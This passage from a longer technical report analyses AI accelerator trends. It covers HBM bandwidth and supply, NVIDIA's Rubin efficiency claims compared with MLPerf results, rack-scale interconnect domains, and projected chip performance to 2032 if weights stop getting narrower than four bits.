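| GB300 | 2025 | HBM3E | 288 | 8 |
| Rubin | 2026 | HBM4 | 288 | 19.2 |
| Hypothetical GPU with eight stacks | – | HBM4E | 384 | 33 |

In *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU*, Mujtaba (2026) mentions HBM4E samples from the South Korean memory maker SK hynix. The last row uses these samples, which hold 48 gigabytes per stack and run at 16 gigabits per second per wire, and assumes that HBM4E keeps the 2,048-bit interface. NVIDIA lists custom HBM for Feynman in 2028 but has not given its bandwidth. Peddie expects it to be a proprietary version of HBM4E or HBM5.

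Bandwidth plans have changed in both directions. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) reports an increase in Rubin's planned bandwidth from 13 to 20.5 terabytes per second. NVIDIA later raised it to 22, then cut it to 19.2. The version of Rubin for eight-GPU servers is slower still, at about 16 terabytes per second per GPU, after NVIDIA reduced the server's total from 176 to 130, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*.

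Even with the cut, bandwidth has grown much faster than the older trend. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that accelerators' memory bandwidth doubled every four years, with a 90% range of three to five years. That is about 19% a year, against 35% for arithmetic in a single number format. From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth rose 5.8-fold in four years, or 55% a year. This compares only two leading chips, and it includes Rubin's second compute die, which gives the package more edge for placing memory. Per die, bandwidth grew 31% a year.

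Narrower weights added to this growth. For the model with 100 billion active parameters, the bound rose from 33 steps per second on the H100 in FP8 to 341 on Rubin in NVFP4, a factor of 10.3. The narrower format accounted for a quarter of that increase on a logarithmic scale. Without it, the bound would have grown 55% a year instead of 79%. If a GPU with eight HBM4E stacks arrived in 2028, the bound would grow 31% a year from Rubin. More stacks per package would raise that rate. TSMC's packaging plans have room for them, but adding them depends on memory supply and power.

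In 2023, Ho and colleagues gave a figure of 5 picojoules per bit for external memory. At that rate, reading at full bandwidth takes about 130 watts on an H100, or 19% of its power limit. On Rubin it would take about 770 watts, or 33% to 43% of the 1,800 to 2,300 watts assumed earlier. HBM4 probably uses less energy per bit than this. But under a fixed power limit, bandwidth can't grow by half every year unless energy per bit falls nearly as fast or the arithmetic circuits get less power.

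### Memory prices and supply

The market research firm TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise from $1.67 per gigabit to $3.70 in 2027 and puts HBM4 at $3 to $5.50 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). At those HBM4 prices, the memory for one Rubin GPU would cost about $6,900 to $12,700. The investment bank Cantor heard in August that SK hynix was charging NVIDIA $32 per gigabyte (박, 2026, *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*). At that price, the memory would cost about $9,200 per GPU.

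Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* estimates that memory already accounts for 62% of the $38,900 cost of a Vera Rubin Superchip, which combines two GPUs and a CPU. The share was about 53% in the previous generation. Both figures include the CPU's ordinary memory.

Supply is unlikely to catch up soon, because HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as ordinary memory. SK hynix said in October that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could ship. Its contracts and deals still under negotiation cover its output through 2029, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). The same article suggests that NVIDIA cut Rubin's bandwidth so that more memory would qualify, since more chips pass at a lower speed. NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this explanation.

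The shortage affects capacity more directly than bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* mentions designs with as little as 192 gigabytes, some of which go back from HBM4E to HBM4. Eight stacks of eight memory chips would give that amount at Rubin's density. An 8-chip stack has a third less capacity than a 12-chip stack, but it has the same number of wires, so it doesn't necessarily lose any bandwidth. Cantor's contacts said NVIDIA preferred the shorter stacks so that it could keep shipping about 15 million GPUs. Developers could fit the same model into less memory when they could still halve the size of its weights. With weights fixed at 4.5 bits, less memory means using more GPUs per copy of the model or serving fewer requests at once.

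### Keeping the weights in on-chip memory

Some chips avoid HBM reads by keeping weights in SRAM next to the arithmetic circuits. NVIDIA entered this market by buying the assets of Groq, a chip start-up, for $20 billion in December 2025. Each Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit) has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second. That is nearly eight times Rubin's bandwidth but less than a five-hundredth of its capacity. An LPU can read its entire memory in 3.3 microseconds, while Rubin needs 15 milliseconds.

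A rack of 256 LPUs has 128 gigabytes of SRAM with a total bandwidth of 40 petabytes per second, and ServeTheHome puts its peak rate at 315 petaFLOP/s in FP8. That is 8 operations per byte, compared with 911 for Rubin in the same format. A batch of four requests is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, so the rack can respond quickly to each user without leaving most of its circuits idle. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reports 3,400 tokens per second with a context of 100,000 tokens.

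The disadvantage of the LPU racks is their small memory capacity. GLM-5's weights in eight bits would fill six racks, or 1,536 chips, but would fit on three Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA therefore sells the LPU racks as a complement to its GPU racks. Cerebras's wafer-sized processors each have 44 gigabytes of SRAM, enough for 78 billion parameters at 4.5 bits. According to SemiAnalysis, such specialised hardware is also less flexible. An operator can move GPUs between fast and cheap services within hours, but the share of specialised chips in a data centre is fixed until someone replaces them.

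SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking, so SRAM-based designs depend on narrower weights even more than GPUs do. If the LPU stored weights at 4.5 bits, GLM-5 would need four racks instead of six, and halving the width again would reduce that to two.

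## From single chips to racks

NVIDIA now makes most of its performance claims per rack or per megawatt of electricity. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* that the company pitches Rubin more as a cheaper way to produce AI output than as a faster chip, treating electricity as scarcer than silicon. In August NVIDIA gave Rubin's specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre. ServeTheHome lists 1.4 zettaFLOP/s (1.4 × 10²¹) for FP4 training. That corresponds to 40,000 GPUs at 35 petaFLOP/s each, with 2.5 kilowatts of site power per GPU.

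Such figures can keep rising even if number formats stop at FP4, but not every increase comes from better chips.

### Scale-up domains

A scale-up domain is a group of accelerators with links fast enough to let them work on one model almost as a single device. Hopper servers have domains of 8 GPUs, while Blackwell and Rubin racks have domains of 72. NVIDIA plans domains of 144, 576 and 1,152.

Links outside the NVLink domain are much slower. Each Blackwell GPU can send 0.9 terabytes per second over NVLink. The network card that NVIDIA introduced with Blackwell Ultra carries 800 gigabits, or 0.1 terabytes, per second (Patel, Xie and Nishball, *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, 2025).

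When more linked GPUs share a model, each one stores and reads a smaller part of the weights, which leaves more memory capacity and bandwidth for the cached context of additional requests. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert can also serve requests from all the linked GPUs, which is why NVIDIA recommends software that spreads the experts over all 72 GPUs. But the GPUs have to exchange results at every layer, which takes longer when more GPUs take part.

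Suppose a model has 800 gigabytes of weights and each request has 2 gigabytes of cached context. Each GPU reads 8 terabytes per second, like a GB300, and every step reads all the weights. Assume that communication takes 1 millisecond per step with 8 GPUs and 4 milliseconds with 72. To give each user 50 tokens per second, a step can take at most 20 milliseconds:

- With 8 GPUs, 19 milliseconds remain for reading, enough for 152 gigabytes per GPU. The weights take 100 of these, which leaves room for 26 requests, or 1,300 tokens per second per GPU.
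- With 72 GPUs, 16 milliseconds remain, enough for 128 gigabytes. The weights take only 11, which leaves room for 58 requests, or about 2,900 tokens per second per GPU.

The advantage of the larger domain depends heavily on the speed each user gets:

| Tokens/s for each user | Tokens/s per GPU, 8 GPUs | Tokens/s per GPU, 72 GPUs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,840 | 3,140 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 1,300 | 2,920 | 2.2 |
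| 70 | 220 | 2,490 | 11 |

At 70 tokens per second, the small domain spends nearly the whole step reading weights. (The ratio of 11 is somewhat too high, because a batch of only 25 requests wouldn't use every expert.)

Domains larger than 72 GPUs add much less. Reading the weights takes 12.5 milliseconds per step with 8 GPUs and 1.4 with 72, so enlarging the domain further can save at most 1.4 milliseconds. At 50 tokens per second, going to 144 GPUs would raise throughput per GPU by 5% if communication took no longer, but an extra 0.7 milliseconds of communication would cancel the gain.

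### More chips, better chips and better use

A rack's throughput is the number of chips, times each chip's peak throughput, times the fraction of that peak it achieves. Software alone can change that fraction a great deal. NVIDIA reports that GB300 racks processed up to 2.7 times as many tokens on DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, as they had six months earlier. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* contrasts this with the 3.1-fold gain that AMD got from a new chip in the same benchmark round.

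Peak compute rate, memory bandwidth and the size of the NVLink domain all increased from Hopper to Blackwell Ultra. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 57.5 simultaneous AI agents per GPU for the GB300 rack and 1.4 for the H200, a ratio of 41. Per megawatt, the ratio is 24. The peak rate in each chip's narrowest format rose only 7.5-fold and memory bandwidth 1.7-fold, so the larger domain and its software must account for much of the gain. Rubin's domain is the same size as Blackwell's, so Rubin can't get a similar gain from enlarging it.

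### The claim of ten times the throughput per unit of energy

In July 2026 NVIDIA claimed that Rubin delivers up to 10 times Blackwell's throughput per unit of energy on agentic work, in which a model takes many steps and calls tools. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles down on AI factories* (2026) reports the same figure from the cloud company CoreWeave, which ran DeepSeek-R1 on Rubin and GB200 racks. Some of the optimisations used in the Rubin run had also raised the GB200's throughput per megawatt more than fourfold in three months. If CoreWeave's baseline was a GB200 without them, the gain from hardware would be closer to 2.5-fold.

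In August, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) raised the claimed gain in work per watt to up to 30 times. It compares Rubin with the GB300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, using recorded coding sessions from SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark. ServeTheHome notes that the contexts were longer than 140,000 tokens and that the advantage rose from 10 to 30 times as per-user speed increased.

The most detailed comparison comes from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that replays coding and office tasks. The median context in these tasks grows from about 30,000 tokens to 200,000 by the 300th response. NVIDIA (2026) compared provisional Rubin results with GB300 results on the large model Kimi K3, with each user receiving at least 50 tokens per second.

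| | Rubin | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 | 0.67 |
| Requests at once, per GPU | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| Tokens/s for each user | 50.4 | 56.2 | 0.9 |
| Tokens/s per GPU | 1,294 | 46 | 28 |
| Kilowatts per GPU | 3.15 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Tokens/s per kilowatt | 410 | 37 | 11 |

Rubin has 2.3 times the GB300's FP4 rate and 2.75 times its bandwidth at the 22 terabytes per second that NVIDIA announced, or 2.4 times at the revised 19.2. But it used 2.5 times the power in this test, so the chip itself was hardly better per kilowatt. Nearly all of the 11-fold gain came from serving 32 requests per GPU instead of one. The GB300 was near the top of its speed range, where throughput collapses, as it does for the small domain in the example above. It also ran faster than the test required, so it could probably have served a few more requests. Answers took longer to begin on Rubin, at least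 4.7 seconds for the slowest tenth of requests, compared with 2.3 on the GB300.

Blackwell handles much larger batches under easier conditions. CoreWeave served 16,384 simultaneous DeepSeek-R1 requests on 68 GB200 GPUs, or about 240 per GPU.

Rubin's lead is much smaller when a benchmark measures total work without such a strict speed requirement. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) puts 72 Rubin GPUs 95% ahead of the GB300. NVIDIA's totals for DeepSeek-R1 work out to 16,400 tokens per second for each of 72 Rubin GPUs and 9,400 for each of 288 GB300s, a ratio of 1.75. In training, NVIDIA (2026) reports gains of 1.4 to 2 times per GPU across seven MLPerf benchmarks, with a median of 1.5. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3, where 1,024 Rubin GPUs reached the training target in 4.14 minutes and the same number of GB300s took 8.03 minutes. All these gains would be smaller per kilowatt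 because a Rubin GPU draws more power.

A forecast of training or high-volume inference should therefore assume that Rubin brings a gain of 1.4 to 2 times per GPU over the GB300. Customers who want fast answers from very large models with long contexts do get the tenfold gain, but its size depends on the point at which the older system's throughput drops sharply, and it would shrink if better software moved that point.

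### Fitting more GPUs into the same power budget

A data centre has to reserve enough power for each rack's peaks, so some of its supply usually goes unused. Rubin's power supplies store energy and release it during short peaks. NVIDIA says this lowers average power by about 10% compared with its previous smoothing method, and peaks measured over 50 milliseconds by about 20%. ServeTheHome reports a 13% reduction in peak power for language-model training.

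NVIDIA combines this with software called DSX MaxLPS, which manages power across GPUs, racks and cooling and runs the GPUs at more efficient settings. The company claims operators can install up to 40% more GPUs in the same power budget, with minimal effect on performance. At 40% more, each GPU gets 1 / 1.4 = 71% of the power. If the whole saving came from slower clocks, the 2.7th-power rule from TSMC's figures implies that each GPU would run at 88% of its old speed, and the site would do 1.4 × 0.88 = 1.24 times as much work. If it all came from reserved but unused power, the site would do 1.4 times as much work.

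This works only once, because operators can't recover more power than they had left idle. It also requires 40% more GPUs and doesn't improve performance per GPU. The figures for the 100-megawatt site already assume MaxLPS, so adding the 40% to them would count it twice.

### Kyber and the multi-rack systems

The current 72-GPU rack design is called Oberon. In 2025 NVIDIA announced a denser successor, Kyber, for Rubin Ultra in 2027. Kyber turns the servers on their sides and replaces thousands of cables with a midplane, a large circuit board that connects GPUs to switches. The table gives the roadmap as Patel and colleagues described it in March 2026, with later reports in the last column.

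| System | Design | Planned for | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | One Kyber rack | Rubin Ultra, 2027 | Delayed to 2028 |
| NVL576 | Eight Oberon racks | Rubin Ultra, 2027 | Late, or small volumes only |
| NVL1152 | Eight Kyber racks | Feynman, 2028 | No change reported |

SemiAnalysis reported the delays in posts on 6 July, which 龙 describes in detail in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*. The main cause was the midplane, which has 78 layers made by pressing three 26-layer boards together, with copper lines no more than 25 micrometres wide. Using cables instead would take more than 20,000 of them and add over 30% to the weight. SemiAnalysis also said NVIDIA had dropped a stopgap that put two Oberon racks back to back, because cloud companies objected to its odd design and the work of maintaining it.

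NVIDIA denied that Kyber was delayed, according to *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026). Supply-chain sources in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) didn't expect a delay to change the chip roadmap. If SemiAnalysis is right, however, NVIDIA's main domain size will stay at 72 GPU packages from the GB200 in 2024 until 2028. Rubin Ultra is reportedly back to two dies per package, so the amount of silicon in each domain wouldn't grow either.

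### From copper to optical links

Copper links are cheap and use little power, but their signals fade within a few metres at these data rates. Designers therefore pack GPUs as densely as they can. The Next Platform describes the practice as using copper wherever possible and optics only where necessary.

Switches also limit how many GPUs can be linked in one domain. Each Rubin Ultra GPU in a Kyber rack has 72 links, one to each of 72 switch chips, and each switch chip has 144 ports, one for each GPU. Any GPU can therefore reach any other through a single switch, but no ports are left for more GPUs. Building a larger domain means using switches with more ports, accepting slower connections between some GPUs, or adding a second layer of switches, which increases delay and cost.

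NVL576 takes the last approach, with copper inside each rack and optical links between racks. An earlier version for the GB200 used separate plug-in optical modules, which Patel and colleagues say made it too expensive. NVIDIA now plans to use co-packaged optics (CPO), which put the converter between electrical and optical signals in the same package as the switch chip. Patel and colleagues expect large volumes of CPO only with Feynman's NVL1152. NVIDIA's technical blog describes optical links only between that system's racks, but Jensen Huang told analysts the system would be "all CPO".

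### Google's TPU pods and AMD's Helios

Google already links far more chips. Its Ironwood TPU, announced in 2025, comes in pods of up to 9,216 chips, with optical links between racks. But that number is not directly comparable to the 72 in an NVL72 rack, because each Ironwood chip connects directly only to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. In a 16 × 24 × 24 grid, a message to the farthest chip takes 8 + 12 + 12 = 32 hops, while a message in an NVL72 rack passes through one switch. The grid suits training, where chips can mostly exchange data with neighbours in a regular pattern, but is less suited to mixture-of-experts inference, where any chip may need to send data to any other.

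AMD's Helios rack has a domain of 72 GPUs, the same as NVIDIA's. SemiAnalysis thinks the Kyber delay gives AMD's later MI500X and Google's TPU v8i a chance to surpass Rubin Ultra in domain size. Domain sizes may therefore keep growing through other makers even if NVIDIA's progress stalls.

### Where larger domains stop helping

Supplying power to each rack is already difficult. At the 3.15 kilowatts per GPU in the Kimi K3 test, 72 GPUs need 227 kilowatts, and a 144-GPU Kyber rack would need about 450. At 50 volts, the Kyber rack would draw 9,000 amperes. NVIDIA is moving to 800 volts, which cuts the current to under 600 amperes, but ServeTheHome mentions reports that those racks were also late. Patel, Xie and Nishball expected Kyber to need separate racks for power, cooling and switches. Spreading a domain over several racks avoids the density problem but requires optical links.

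Model size is a tighter limit for inference. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.6 terabytes at 4.5 bits each, or 8% of the memory in a Rubin rack. Larger domains would help more if models grew. In the worked example, a model with four times the weights would gain 27% when the domain grows from 72 to 144 GPUs, compared with 5% for the original model. Longer contexts wouldn't have the same effect, because each request needs its own cache and a larger domain doesn't reduce it.

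Developers already train models across many domains. NVIDIA reports that Rubin kept more than 97% of its efficiency on DeepSeek-V3 when training scaled from 256 GPUs, which already spanned several domains, to 1,024. A larger domain could therefore recover little efficiency at that scale. Much larger runs lose more to communication and might benefit more.

For current models, the step from 8 to 72 GPUs therefore probably gave the largest gain available from domain size. A forecast to 2030 could reasonably assume that the next doubling of domain size will add 5–30% to inference throughput per GPU and close to nothing for training. The 30% figure would apply only if models grow several-fold.

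## Projecting chip performance without further bit halving

A forecaster can treat each source of growth as a separate lever and multiply the yearly contributions:

yearly growth = number formats × complex instructions × process × sparsity × die area

A lever that raises performance by 10% a year has an annual factor of 1.10. The factor for a one-time lever drops to 1 once chips reach its limit, while the factor for a recurring lever stays above 1. Past values come from Dally's accounting for 2012 to 2024. If a lever multiplied performance by F over those twelve years, its annual factor was F^(1/12).

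| Lever | Gain over 12 years | Factor a year | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 32 | 1.33 | Nothing, if halving stops at FP4 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 1.23 | At most 1.11 in total |
| Process | 3 | 1.10 | Recurring |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.06 | Nothing in dense rates |
| Die area | 2 | 1.06 | Recurring, but irregular |
| Product | 4,800 | 2.03 | |

Setting the number-format factor to 1 lowers the product from 2.03 to 1.52. The model treats the factors as independent, which is only roughly true. An extra die, for example, contributes its full factor only if the package can also power and cool it.

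### Four growth rates from 2026 to 2032

The projections start from Rubin's dense FP4 rate of 35 petaFLOP/s in 2026, so the projected rate in 2032 is 35 × g⁶ petaFLOP/s, where g is the yearly growth factor. In 2025, Patel and colleagues gave this rate as 33.3 petaFLOP/s; using their figure would lower every result by 5%.

| Growth factor a year | What continues | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
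| 2.03 | Every lever, including narrower formats | 140 | 590 | 2,400 |
| 1.52 | Every lever except narrower formats | 81 | 190 | 430 |
| 1.36 | Epoch AI's trend in 16-bit performance | 65 | 120 | 220 |
| 1.16 | Process and die area only | 47 | 63 | 86 |

For chip performance to keep growing 2.03-fold a year, narrower formats would have to supply a further 5.7-fold gain by 2032. Over the twelve years Dally covers, chips went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings. At the same pace, numbers would shrink to 1.4 bits by 2032 and reach the one-bit minimum in 2034.

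The 1.52 case removes that gain but still relies on two other sources of improvement that are nearly exhausted. It needs a factor of 3.5 from complex instructions, although eliminating all the remaining instruction overhead would give at most 1.11. It also needs a factor of 1.4 from sparsity, which a dense rate doesn't count. Removing sparsity alone lowers the growth factor to 1.43 and the 2032 result to 300 petaFLOP/s. For the 1.52 case to hold, something else, such as much larger packages, would have to replace a gain of nearly fivefold.

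The 1.36 case is based on measured growth, not on the list of levers. Epoch AI attributes this growth to rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialised for AI. The measured growth also includes any gains from higher chip power and added dies. Epoch's 2023 study estimated that FP32 performance grew between 31% and 39% a year, which would give 180 to 250 petaFLOP/s in 2032. That range covers only the uncertainty in fitting the past trend, so the real uncertainty is wider.

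Del Sozzo and colleagues found faster growth in FP16 performance, at 62% a year, which would give about 630 petaFLOP/s. But their series includes one halving of the number format and the introduction of tensor cores, neither of which can recur under the assumption here. NVIDIA's 16-bit performance has grown 44% a year since the V100, a period that excludes both jumps, and that rate would give 310 petaFLOP/s.

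The 1.16 case is probably too low because it leaves out most of the growth in chip power. TSMC's processes add 15% a year to efficiency, and power grew by 12% a year in Dally's figures. Together, these rates give an annual growth factor of 1.29, or 160 petaFLOP/s in 2032.

This estimate depends heavily on how fast power consumption grows. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the power consumption of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs doubled about every 15 years, or grew 5% a year. Growth at that rate would give 110 petaFLOP/s, while the roughly 30% annual growth from the H100 to Rubin would give 390 petaFLOP/s. The gap between these figures is larger than the effect of halving the number format's bit width once more.

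### What the chips would need

One way to check each projection is to estimate how much silicon and power it would require. TSMC's figures imply that new processes would make a compute die 11% faster a year if it kept Rubin's area and power. At that rate, a die in 2032 would be 1.87 times as fast as one of Rubin's. Rubin has two dies, each drawing roughly 0.9 to 1.15 kilowatts including its share of the memory.

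| Growth factor a year | Petaflop/s in 2032 | Compute dies needed | Kilowatts per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.03 | 2,400 | 75 | 67–86 |
| 1.52 | 430 | 13 | 12–15 |
| 1.36 | 220 | 7 | 6–8 |
| 1.16 | 86 | 3 | 2–3 |

Even without memory, the fastest case needs nearly twice the area of the 40-reticle wafer-scale package that TSMC plans for 2029. Thirteen dies are slightly more than TSMC expects to fit side by side in 2028, though stacking could make room for them. Seven dies fit within its plans, but six to eight kilowatts per GPU is about three times what Rubin draws, so even the 1.36 case requires large improvements in cooling and power delivery.

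Designers could reduce these requirements by moving more of the chip's circuitry to FP4. Rubin's 35 petaFLOP/s already includes a large shift of this kind, without which its FP4 rate would be about 16 petaFLOP/s. Another shift of the same size would multiply the FP4 rate by 2.2 without adding silicon, but any work left in BF16 would then take an even larger share of the running time. Forecasts that start from 35 petaFLOP/s and apply a 16-bit trend assume that the chip's circuitry stays divided between formats as it is on Rubin.

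### Which case fits NVIDIA's roadmap

NVIDIA's March 2026 roadmap matched the fastest case for one year. The four-die Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, would have reached about 70 petaFLOP/s in dense FP4, almost exactly the 71 petaFLOP/s projected from growth of 2.03 times a year. The planned increase came entirely from doubling the number of dies.

If NVIDIA has gone back to two dies, as later reports suggest, the 2027 GPU will stay near Rubin's 35 petaFLOP/s, below the 41 petaFLOP/s projected in even the slowest case. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* reports that NVIDIA plans to make up the shortfall by selling more Rubin racks of the existing design, which would raise total computing power but not performance per GPU.

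For Feynman, in 2028, NVIDIA has announced die stacking and custom memory but no peak rate, as The Next Platform notes. TSMC's figures for the A16 process allow a rough estimate:

| Assumed design | Dense FP4 in 2028 (petaFLOP/s) | Growth factor a year from Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin's silicon area and power | 52 | 1.22 |
| Rubin's power, 1.5 times the silicon | 66 | 1.38 |
| Twice Rubin's silicon and power | 105 | 1.73 |

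In the middle row, the designer uses A16's full energy saving by adding silicon and leaving the clock unchanged. If Rubin uses N3P, which is slightly more efficient than the N3E process assumed in the estimate, the result falls to about 60 petaFLOP/s and growth falls to 1.31 times a year.

Using stacked dies doesn't necessarily put Feynman in the last row. Ibarra and colleagues expect its stacking to resemble what AMD has used since the MI300X, with only one layer of compute dies, but The Next Platform expects at least eight half-size dies, which would have twice Rubin's compute area. If the reports about Rubin Ultra are right, the 1.36 case is therefore the best fit through 2028. If NVIDIA instead delivers the four-die design, its 70 petaFLOP/s will be slightly above the 65 that the 1.36 case gives for 2028. Only a Feynman with twice Rubin's silicon and power would beat the 1.52 case.

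Such a jump wouldn't establish a faster trend, because growth could stay high for a few years while designers make packages larger, then fall below 1.36 times a year by 2032 as that option runs out. Growth followed the same pattern after clock frequencies stalled, staying high until designers had used up the alternatives.

### One more halving, to two bits

If a chip released before 2032 multiplied two-bit numbers twice as fast as four-bit ones, the 2032 result on the 1.36 path would rise from 220 to 440 petaFLOP/s, about the same as in the 1.52 case. The doubling would equal 2.3 years of growth at 1.36 times a year, or 4.7 years at 1.16, but it would happen only once, and growth would then continue at the old rate.

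Doubling the stated rate is a reasonable upper limit if the chip's division among formats stays fixed, because the wiring that feeds the multipliers could deliver only twice as many values. A maker could raise the rate further by giving two-bit arithmetic more of the chip, but this would leave less for other formats.

Halving again, from four bits to two, would probably bring a smaller gain, because four-bit multipliers are already small and shrinking them saves less area. In the circuits that Zhao and colleagues generated, the accumulator took 39–66% of the arithmetic area. If two-bit numbers cut the rest to a quarter and the accumulator stayed the same size, the same area would hold 1.3 to 1.8 times as many units.

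Shared scales take up a larger fraction of storage as the values themselves shrink. A two-bit format with NVFP4's blocks would use 2.5 bits per value instead of 4.5, reducing memory reads by a factor of 1.8 rather than 2. If accuracy required a scale for every eight values, the format would use 3 bits per value and the factor would fall to 1.5.

Accuracy is the largest uncertainty. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* that FP4 has so few levels that accuracy depends entirely on how well the format scales them. A two-bit format has only four codes for each value, compared with 16 in FP4. Under the scaling law from Kumar and colleagues, doubling the speed wouldn't make up for the accuracy lost in going from four bits to two. Later training methods were more accurate at four bits than the law predicted, so they might be at two bits as well.

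Developers would therefore probably keep part of the model in FP4. If two-bit arithmetic were 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as FP4 and handled half the work, the whole calculation would run only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. That gain is smaller than one year of growth at the 1.36 rate.

Current hardware gives developers little reason to try weights restricted to two or three levels. Dropbox's *How low-bit inference enables efficient AI* says that such weights can't make full use of GPU matrix units, and that custom hardware for them hasn't been widely adopted because of limited software support and concerns about model quality. A GPU with two-bit circuits would solve the matrix-unit problem but not the other two. Rubin's three-bit lookup mode doesn't solve the matrix-unit problem, because it multiplies in FP8.

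### Dally's tenfold expectation

The most optimistic published forecast comes from the chip industry. In his 2024 slides, Dally expected better sparsity, number representation and data movement to make hardware another ten times more efficient in total. He expected a separate 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient and specialised models, but that gain wouldn't change a chip's peak rate.

The slides give no date for the tenfold gain. NVIDIA's efficiency improved 1,250-fold over the previous twelve years, or by a factor of 1.81 a year, so a tenfold gain would take about four years at that rate. Spread over six years, it would be a factor of 1.47 a year, and process improvements would add to that. If Dally is right and the gain arrives by 2032, the 1.36 case is too low.

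The expectation doesn't depend on halving the bits again. Dally's list of future directions in Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) included smaller numbers, but also these:

- A separate scale for each short group of values, which NVIDIA has since adopted in NVFP4.
- Optimal clipping, which cuts off the largest values in a group so that the others can have finer steps.
- Sparsity in activations, which Rubin now supports, and patterns that keep fewer than two of every four values.
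- Logarithmic numbers, which store the logarithm of a value. Multiplying two values then only requires adding their logarithms.

In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally said that optimal clipping and group scaling make NVFP4 about as accurate as a six-bit format. He also put the relative error of logarithmic numbers at 9%, compared with 13% for floating-point numbers. Logarithmic numbers make multiplication easier but addition harder, and chips could spread the work of converting back over many additions. This could improve efficiency without using fewer bits, though FP4 multipliers are already so small that the saving would be limited.

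A research chip in Dally's 2024 slides gives some support for a large gain. In a test, it performed 95.6 trillion four-bit operations per joule, five to six times as many as Rubin, despite using an older 5-nanometre process. But half of the test inputs were zeros, and the chip has no HBM to power. It also ran at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its voltage range. If that voltage corresponds to its lowest clock of 152 megahertz, the chip does about 2 trillion operations per second per square millimetre, a tenth of Rubin's rate. At that rate, a GPU would need about ten times as much silicon as Rubin to match its speed.

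Progress so far has been too slow for a tenfold gain in six years. Rubin does 1.7 to 2.2 times as many dense FP4 operations per joule as the B200. If the new process contributed a factor of about 1.4, the improvements on Dally's list contributed a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 over two years. At that pace, they would take more than a decade to produce a tenfold gain. This estimate covers only one generation, though, and reducing data movement can speed up real workloads without raising the peak rate.

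Dally's optimism about a tenfold gain conflicts less than it seems with the view of Del Sozzo and colleagues that bit widths can't keep falling. They object to extrapolating a trend that depends on ever shorter numbers, but much of Dally's gain could come from using four-bit numbers better.

### A ceiling based on transistor limits

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu forecast FP32 performance without tensor cores, which keeps gains from narrower formats out of the forecast. They fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Of 21 candidate features, transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress.

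The researchers then extended the trends in both features until each reached a limit. For transistor size, they drew the limit at random, mostly between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. Once transistors stopped shrinking, chips could still add cores by using fewer transistors for each one. The historical minimum was 600,000 transistors per core, or about 2.4 million in GPUs used for machine learning, and they drew the second limit from a range based on these figures.

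Across 1,000 simulations, the median dates for reaching the two limits were 2030 and 2033. Simulated performance levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 0.1 to 1 petaFLOP/s in FP32.

Chips have already passed the lower end of that range. In Epoch AI's collected specifications, the BR100, from the Chinese company Biren, reached 0.26 petaFLOP/s in 2022, and AMD's MI300X reached 0.16 in 2023. No chip listed there is close to 1 petaFLOP/s. The MI300X is a stacked design, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had warned that their model didn't account for stacked designs.

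NVIDIA's FP32 rate has hardly grown, from 0.067 petaFLOP/s on the H100 to 0.08 on Blackwell Ultra, even though the newer GPU has two dies. NVIDIA gave the additional circuitry to tensor cores, so transistor limits don't explain the slow growth. The tensor cores' dense BF16 rate rose from 15 times the FP32 rate on the H100 to 31 times on Blackwell Ultra. An FP32 forecast can therefore be roughly right about ordinary cores and still miss most of the growth in AI performance.

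A forecast that doesn't specify a number format has the opposite problem. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite an Intel projection that chips would reach 1 petaFLOP/s around 2030, but give no format. The H100 had essentially reached that rate in BF16 by 2022, while no chip in Epoch AI's list has reached it in FP32.

A crude conversion puts the 2022 ceiling at 19 to 190 petaFLOP/s in FP4, based on Blackwell Ultra's dense FP4 rate being about 190 times its FP32 rate. Rubin is already within that range, and the 1.36 path would pass the top of it between 2031 and 2032. However, the conversion would change if makers divided the chip differently between formats, and the original model left out stacking and didn't explicitly include heat. Ho and colleagues also estimated a far higher energy limit for CMOS, at about 270 times Rubin's efficiency. For these reasons, the 2022 ceiling is weak evidence that growth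 must stop by 2032.

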